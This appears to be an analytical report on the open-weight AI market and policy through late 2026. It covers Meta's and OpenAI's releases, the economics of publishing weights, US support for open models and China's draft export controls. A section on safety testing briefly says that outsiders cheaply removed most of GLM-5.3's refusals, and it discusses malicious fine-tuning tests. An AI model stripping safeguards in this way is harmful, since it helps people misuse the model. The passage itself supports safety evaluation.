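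OpenAI has done little to follow up on gpt-oss. It adapted the model into a tool for classifying harmful content in October 2025, but no general-purpose successor appears among the most downloaded models of May 2026. By then gpt-oss-120b was almost 11 points behind Kimi K2.6 on Epoch's index, or about nine months of progress at the usual rate. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) still found in November that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

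### Meta, from LLaMA to Muse

Meta had far more influence than OpenAI but later lost most of it. It offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights about a week later. Meta made Llama 2 available for most commercial uses that July. By 2024, people who wanted to make their own model usually started from Llama.

| Measure | Early figure | Peak | Later figure |
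|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's share of new derivatives | 25% (November 2023) | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Qwen's share of new derivatives | 1% (January 2024) | | 69% (February 2026) |
| Meta's share of open-model traffic on OpenRouter | | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (August 2025) |

These figures are Lambert and Brand's. The zero means that no Llama model was among the month's ten most-used open models, though people may still have used one.

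Meta's poor later releases probably explain only part of the fall. Llama's share of derivatives began falling in late 2024, soon after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 and while Meta was still publishing competitive models. The collapse on OpenRouter came later, in the months after April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen3. Meta would probably have lost ground to Qwen even if Llama 4 had not disappointed users, though more slowly.

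People kept downloading old Llama models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 500 million downloads in 2025 of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which were both released in 2024. Lambert and Brand count only 476 million for all Llama models up to March 2026, partly because they remove suspicious spikes. A company with a working Llama system has little reason to replace it, while an OpenRouter customer can switch models by changing one line of code.

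By August 2026 Qwen's lead had become very large. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 4.7 times as many as of Llama, according to Constellation Research. Alibaba's own totals deserve some suspicion. The company claims over 300,000 derivatives, twice Hugging Face's figure. It also claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026), while Hugging Face counted 227 million for Meta and 418 million for Google so far that year.

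Meta has moved away from publishing its models' weights. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that Meta could afford to give models away because it didn't make its money selling access to them. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta launched its next model family, Muse, in 2026 without publishing the weights.

Meta's most lasting effect on the ecosystem may be a standard that it helped to set without planning to. Soon after LLaMA's weights leaked in 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, which let people run the model on ordinary computers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that people now use this program and its file format, GGUF, for models with up to about 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3. The number of models listed in the format grew 464% in seven months. Chinese models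 now benefit from this standard, but it doesn't bring anyone back to Llama.

### Gemma, Nemotron and Ergo

Google, Nvidia and Amazon publish weights for different reasons, and the models they choose to release reflect this.

| | Google's Gemma | Nvidia's Nemotron | Amazon's Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Small models for phones and laptops | Efficient mid-sized models, often with training data | Close to the frontier of about six months earlier |
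| Hardware | From about half a gigabyte of memory for the smallest | One 80-gigabyte chip for a compressed 120-billion-weight model | Amazon's cloud, another host or the customer's own |
| Use | About 10% of new derivatives | 30.7 million downloads, August 2025 to March 2026 | Too new to measure |
| What the company sells | Closed Gemini models, advertising, cloud computing | Chips | Cloud computing, including access to Claude |

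Google can give away Gemma without losing many Gemini customers, because a model with 270 million weights can't do most of the work people pay to use Gemini for. AI World counts over 1,100 public fine-tunes of Gemma 3's smallest version, so people find it useful for narrow tasks. But Lambert and Brand found that neither Gemma 2 nor Gemma 3 improved Google's standing against Qwen much.

Nvidia has the clearest motive to release open models. It sells the chips people need to run them, so it gains if good free models are plentiful, whoever makes them. Hugging Face (2026) named it the strongest open contributor among the large technology companies. The AI Wire reports that Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 models in the first eight months of 2026, partly to show what their chips can do. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 on Lambert and Brand's measure after 60 days,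 below gpt-oss-120b but well above most models of its size.

Researchers like Nemotron because Nvidia publishes more than the weights. In an analysis Nvidia paid for, AI World counted 145 papers that built on Nemotron and were accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026. Nemotron therefore influences what people study, but a citation isn't evidence that a company has adopted the model.

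Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, in December 2026. Unlike a model made with Nova Forge, Ergo can run on any company's computers. Amazon presumably still expects many users to run Ergo on computers they rent from Amazon, and it needs customers more than it needs a strong open model of its own.

The AI Wire reports that most American open models released in 2026 with more than 100 billion weights were modified Chinese models.

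### Why followers publish and leaders sell

Commey writes a laboratory's private payoff from a release policy as:

U = π − χJ

Here π is profit under that policy, J is the harm from misuse over time, and χ is the share of that harm the lab bears. Releasing a leading model's weights cuts its developer's profit, because any cloud company can then run the model and charge little more than its own costs.

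Suppose a leader earns $1 billion a year from a model, a follower earns $20 million, and each would lose 30% of its customers to cheaper hosts if it published its weights. Publishing would cost the leader $300 million a year and the follower $6 million. The follower can recover that much through publicity, recruitment or sales of other products. Actual revenue is similarly concentrated. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, find that the ten best-selling model versions on OpenRouter take 88% of paid revenue in a typical week.

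Commey's formula also implies that if χ is near zero, a follower gains almost nothing by withholding even a dangerous model, because withholding protects little profit and the harm from a release would fall on other people.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why some leaders might publish anyway. In its model, an established developer chooses how open to be, a second company adapts the developer's model for customers, and a new developer may enter later. The newcomer can learn from an open model, but openness also attracts use, and more use now makes the established model cheaper to adapt later. If this benefit is weak or very strong, the established developer does best by being fairly open. When the benefit is in between, the developer restricts openness to slow the newcomer.

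This may describe Alibaba well, since people have made tools and examples for Qwen that make each new version easier to adopt. It fits OpenAI less well, because OpenAI already learns from the millions of people who use its hosted models. But nobody has measured how strong the effect is for either company, so the model can't yet predict which of them will publish.

Commey notes that Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel place the choice earlier, during the race to build a model. This gives the leader another reason to stay closed, because sharing its methods partway through would help every developer behind it, and it has nobody ahead to learn from in return.

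A company can reduce the loss by publishing an old model, as Elon Musk's xAI did with Grok 2.5 in August 2025. It may still give up revenue worth keeping. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, a frontier model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96% in a year. But total revenue there grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the typical frontier model still on sale after a year was earning roughly as much as before. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, that model would have been earning 67% to 78% less.

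A free copy of GPT-5 could also take customers from OpenAI's cheaper new models. OpenAI is retiring GPT-5 this month, and this gives it a good commercial reason to do so without releasing the weights.

### Pressure on prices

Zhang and colleagues found little sign in list prices that open weights force closed developers to charge less. Those developers changed their list prices in under 5% of the months studied. Models lost share mainly to newer and better ones from rivals, and price competition explained almost none of the loss. The price of a given level of quality still fell by about 70% a year, because each new model offered more for the money.

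Zhang and colleagues don't separate open-weight rivals from closed ones, so their study can't show how much of this came from open releases. Their data also come from customers who can switch very easily, while a bank that has spent months checking one model will react more slowly.

Open-weight developers appear to handle much of the work but earn little of the revenue in Vercel's July figures, since their tokens cost on average about a sixth as much as other developers'. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching to open models that were cheaper and at least as good. Closed developers kept that revenue, presumably because customers value familiar suppliers or don't trust benchmark scores.

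No study isolates the effect of gpt-oss. American developers would find it hard to undercut Chinese ones, which the House Homeland Security Committee says are running heavy losses with support from state funds. A cheap American model might win customers who would rather not use a Chinese one, but it is unlikely to push prices much lower than DeepSeek already has.

### Whether others adopted OpenAI's safety test

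The best evidence that safety practices can spread between American and Chinese developers is a framework published in November 2026 by Tse and colleagues, who work at Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI. They say developers should treat malicious fine-tuning tests as "a necessary step for open-weight release", and they cite OpenAI's work on gpt-oss as an example of how to carry them out.

OpenAI deserves only part of the credit. For the recommendation, Tse and colleagues cite a February 2025 paper by Che, Casper and other researchers, published six months before gpt-oss. OpenAI showed that a large company could run such a test on a real product and publish the result.

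The framework asks a developer to consider four things together:

- where people will run the model, and with what oversight;
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to well-funded teams;
- what the most skilled of them could get out of the weights by training them further;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

A developer should set a stricter limit on dangerous skills for an open model than for a hosted one, because it can still control the hosted model after release. If the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, the developer publishes the model. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer can release the model in stages or to approved users. If the model crosses a "red line", such as serious help with biological weapons, the developer suspends the release.

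Tse and colleagues want developers to test an open model most thoroughly if it is ahead of the closed frontier, and less if it is well behind. OpenAI probably did more testing on gpt-oss than this framework would have required. Tse and colleagues also want developers to add up the risk from successive releases, which a marginal-risk test can miss.

It is unclear whether Z.ai follows the framework, which is voluntary and appeared after GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues present that model's delayed release as a good example and say that safety evaluations came first, but they don't say whether Z.ai tried malicious fine-tuning. Outsiders later removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals cheaply. Z.ai could settle the question by publishing a malicious fine-tuning test with its next large model. Alibaba and Moonshot, which matter more than Z.ai for how many people use open weights, did not help write the framework.

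A company doesn't need to publish weights to have this kind of influence. Tse and colleagues also draw on Anthropic's research into filtering training data, even though Anthropic keeps all its Claude models closed. File formats and tools can spread in the same way. For example, people already run Kimi K3 inside Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's open release gave it a reason to develop a test for open weights and a model to try it on, but others could copy the method because OpenAI published it.

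### Washington's support for American open models

The Trump administration has encouraged open releases since its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which said that open models could become global standards and had geostrategic value. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, and proposed making computing power easier for start-ups and researchers to get. OpenAI published gpt-oss less than two weeks later, but it had announced in March that it intended to do so, so the plan didn't prompt the release.

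Officials have since pressed harder for open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the country needed more of them to compete with China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed similar calls the same day. In November, two senior House Republicans urged Trump to support low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

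Congress has moved slowly. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152, passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026. Its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), says it would have the Commerce Department identify barriers to adopting American open models and work with companies to remove them. The department would also assess the risks of Chinese models and publish a comparison of cost, performance and adoption.

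Such a comparison would be useful, because most current figures come from companies and researchers with an interest in the result. But Evans's summary mentions no money for training a model, so the bill would mainly promote models that companies have already decided to publish. The bill would also have to define what counts as American. It covers models that US persons develop and make available, and excludes those developed by companies under Chinese control. An American company's modified version of Qwen or Kimi could arguably be included or excluded, and many of the largest American open models are modified versions like these.

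Businesses that use open weights have a different priority. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour that would legally protect developers who publish weights under set conditions. This could matter to developers who worry about being blamed for what strangers do with their models. The June order against Claude Fable 5 gives developers another reason to hesitate before publishing weights. Anthropic could comply by switching the model off, but a company that had already published the weights could not have complied.

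Subsidies may not help as much as their supporters expect. In Xu and colleagues' model, the established developer can absorb a subsidy for adoption by raising its price and changing how open it is. Legal protection and cheap computing also wouldn't replace the revenue OpenAI or Anthropic would lose by publishing their best models. They would make more difference to developers that don't depend on selling access, such as the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute publishes its training data and code as well as its weights, and people downloaded its models 14.8 million times between August 2025 and March 2026, about half as often as Nvidia's.

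## China's limits on its own open-weight models

Even with more American releases, people who want the strongest open weights still depend on Chinese companies to publish them and on the Chinese government to allow it. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would require a licence for some of those releases, though it promised to grant the licences almost automatically.

### Why Chinese developers publish weights

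The best-documented motives for open release are reputation and outside help. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories see it as a way to gain credibility abroad. Many of them also argue that the technology keeps improving when a community fine-tunes and adapts the models.

Companies also expect to earn money indirectly. Alibaba gives away Qwen and sells cloud computing to the people who use it. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for its main language model, which could bring Alibaba cloud customers from across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek and Z.ai don't have their own cloud businesses, but DeepSeek has reportedly installed its models on site for Chinese public bodies. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from its paid API tripled after it released Kimi K3, although a better model might have raised sales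 even if its weights had not been released.

Competition pushed some developers to release open-weight models too. Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models.

China's government has promoted open-source AI since its 2017 national AI plan. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the government mostly helped by creating good conditions, such as a supply of well-trained engineers, rather than by paying companies to publish weights. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before its V3 model made it famous, so state support is a poor explanation for its openness.

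People also commonly infer that Chinese companies publish weights to reach foreigners who don't trust a server run from China. Airbnb's use of Qwen on American servers shows why a customer might want the weights, but it doesn't show Alibaba's reason for publishing them.

The same is true of the idea that developers publish their models because they lack the chips to serve many customers. Meinhardt and colleagues cite the chip shortage as a reason for designing efficient models, not for publishing them. A company that can't meet demand could sensibly let others host its models, but Moonshot's rising API sales suggest it had some spare capacity.

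### Licences, closed models and delays in 2026

Chinese licences became much looser between 2024 and 2025. In 2026 Moonshot tightened its terms, but DeepSeek did not.

| Model | Released | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3-billion-weight version (Alibaba) | September 2024 | Research only |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Almost any use |
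| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | Almost any use |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | Almost any use, but very large products must credit Kimi |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Almost any use |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Large hosting businesses must negotiate with Moonshot |

For Kimi K2, "very large" meant a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. K3's condition affects companies that would compete with Moonshot's own API by running the model and selling access to it. Moonshot therefore had a good commercial reason for the change, regardless of what officials wanted.

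Some developers have kept newer models closed. Baidu did not release the weights of ERNIE 5.0, the successor to its open models. Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed, but *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) refers to an open version of the much larger Qwen3.8-Max, so Alibaba hasn't simply become more closed with each generation. Investors could push companies to keep more models closed. DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, and will presumably have to show them more revenue than free downloads bring in.

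Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to do safety work. Neither delay made much difference to people waiting for the weights.

More seriously, authorities in Beijing reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes this to a Reuters report from July. Li's *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* (2026) reported that Beijing was also considering controls on weights, training data and chip designs. The consultancy Trivium China thought the talks could change how Chinese developers release weights, and that Beijing had to balance priorities including competitiveness and security risk.

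Meinhardt and colleagues saw "no imminent signs of a policy shift" in December 2025, but warned that a national security threat could quickly cause one. Anthropic's Mythos models may have been such a threat. AsiaOne reports that the models' hacking capabilities worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to seek similar models of their own.

### What the October draft would control

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power.

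The outright export bans would cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and large models trained on China's "core data", the data it considers most sensitive. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure among the banned exports. Companies would need a licence to export AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, some AI chip designs, and models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

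They would also need one for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these conditions, according to 荣:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion weights;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The computing threshold is the same as in the American rule of January 2025. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is above the size limit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the top ten. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) expects the draft to give Chinese companies clearer limits when they expand abroad. But the ranking condition is less clear than the others because different tests rank models differently.

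How a company supplies a restricted model matters as much as how capable the model is. On the day of the announcement, a commerce ministry spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app | No export licence |
| As a light version on their own device | No export licence |
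| From the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installed on other computers abroad | Ordinary licence |
| By downloading newly published weights | Automatic licence |
| By downloading weights that were already public | No export licence |

A Chinese company could therefore give a model to everyone more easily than it could install a private copy for one foreign bank. The controls would make more sense as a way for Beijing to supervise private deals than as a way to keep capabilities from foreigners. 荣 traces the controls partly to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked that sale in April 2026.

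The spokesperson said companies that publish AI technology could export it almost as soon as they reported it. An automatic licence would still give the government notice of each release and a licensing step it could slow down later. The 2025 American rule, by contrast, exempted published weights.

The ban on malicious-code technology could matter more than the licences, because automatic approval covers restricted technology but not banned technology. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses the ban alongside GLM-5.3, whose weights are exempt as public technology because they had been available since August. A successor that was better at writing exploits wouldn't be exempt. If officials counted such a general-purpose model as malicious-code technology, Z.ai couldn't legally publish it. The spokesperson didn't clarify whether they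 would.

### Registration before the final list

Some requirements took effect at once. From 16 October until the final catalogue applies, companies must register before they export a listed technology, even if the export was already under way. Registration covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and deals that give a foreigner control of the technology's owner. Companies must report the recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. These requirements fit a contract better than a public download, because the developer doesn't know who will download the model.

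Developers seem to be registering open releases anyway. On 22 October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately responded to Reuters' request for comment, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the approval mainly concerned transfers of the underlying technology.

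Public comments closed on 15 November. The ministries don't appear to have issued a final list by early December, so the registration rules presumably still apply.

### What would happen if the releases stopped

Copies people had already downloaded would keep working, so, as Sharma argues, users depend on the next release. If nobody published a better open-weight model for a year and closed models kept improving at their recent pace, the gap on Epoch AI's index would grow from about 8 points to about 22. That is more than the 19-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5.5 Pro in May.

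Users could delay this by training the old weights further, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5. But a national AI programme trying to keep up with closed models would soon need another base model.

Officials could also stop only the releases that need a licence, which would leave most users unaffected. Alibaba's most downloaded models have fewer than ten billion weights, far below the draft's size limit, and are unlikely to rank in the world's top ten. The restriction would mainly hurt organisations that can host a model as large as Kimi K3, and cloud companies that sell access to such models. Organisations that didn't need the weights could still use Chinese models through an API, but would have to send their data to a Chinese company.

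Open-weight suppliers outside China have improved. In December 2025, 23 of the 25 highest-scoring open models in a ranking that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce were Chinese. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and France's Mistral Large 3, tied for second place. A year later, Amazon's Ergo lagged by only about six months. If Amazon kept publishing models that good, losing the Chinese ones would probably add months to the open-weight lag, rather than the year or so it would have added in May 2026.

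One release doesn't show that Amazon will keep publishing open models. Nvidia has a steadier reason to publish because it sells chips, and Sharma notes that it is already making deals with governments that want their own AI systems. But many large American open models in 2026 were modified Chinese ones, so their developers would also need a new base. Southeast Asian developers have hedged by building their main regional models on both American and Chinese bases, which should make switching easier.

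It is hard to predict how Western companies would respond. With fewer free models to compete against, Amazon or Mistral could win more users by releasing open models, but OpenAI would also be under less pressure to release another one.

### Openness while behind, control once ahead

Beijing's draft seems to fit the simple theory that countries favour openness while they are behind and control once they are ahead. Some arguments in the Chinese state press support this theory. Analysts told Global Times that China used to rely on imported technology but now exports its own, so it has to keep core technologies from leaking. An executive at a solar company described the approach as opening up mature technologies while protecting advanced ones.

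The timing fits the theory less well, because China's best models were still months behind the American frontier when Beijing proposed the controls, and China led only among open-weight models. The attempted sale of Manus and fear of AI hacking better explain why Beijing acted in 2026. The theory fits Washington's recent behaviour better, since American officials began calling for more open models after Chinese open models had taken the lead. For companies, profit is a simpler explanation than national rank.

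Beijing also has reasons to keep allowing open releases. Sharma argues that popular Chinese models create demand for Chinese clouds and chips. When DeepSeek released a model in the spring of 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day. Open models don't always bring in such business abroad. In 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. But China is still seeking foreign customers, and its commerce ministry promises easier technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body based in Shanghai.

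The releases of 2026 are the strongest evidence against a general closure. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in the same month as the reported talks, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a month later despite the model's hacking ability. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within six days of the draft, so the new procedure doesn't have to be slow, though a model with greater hacking ability might not get through as easily. Alibaba and Z.ai had both taken part in the July talks, but Yuyuan Tantian did not name either among the companies that had registered.
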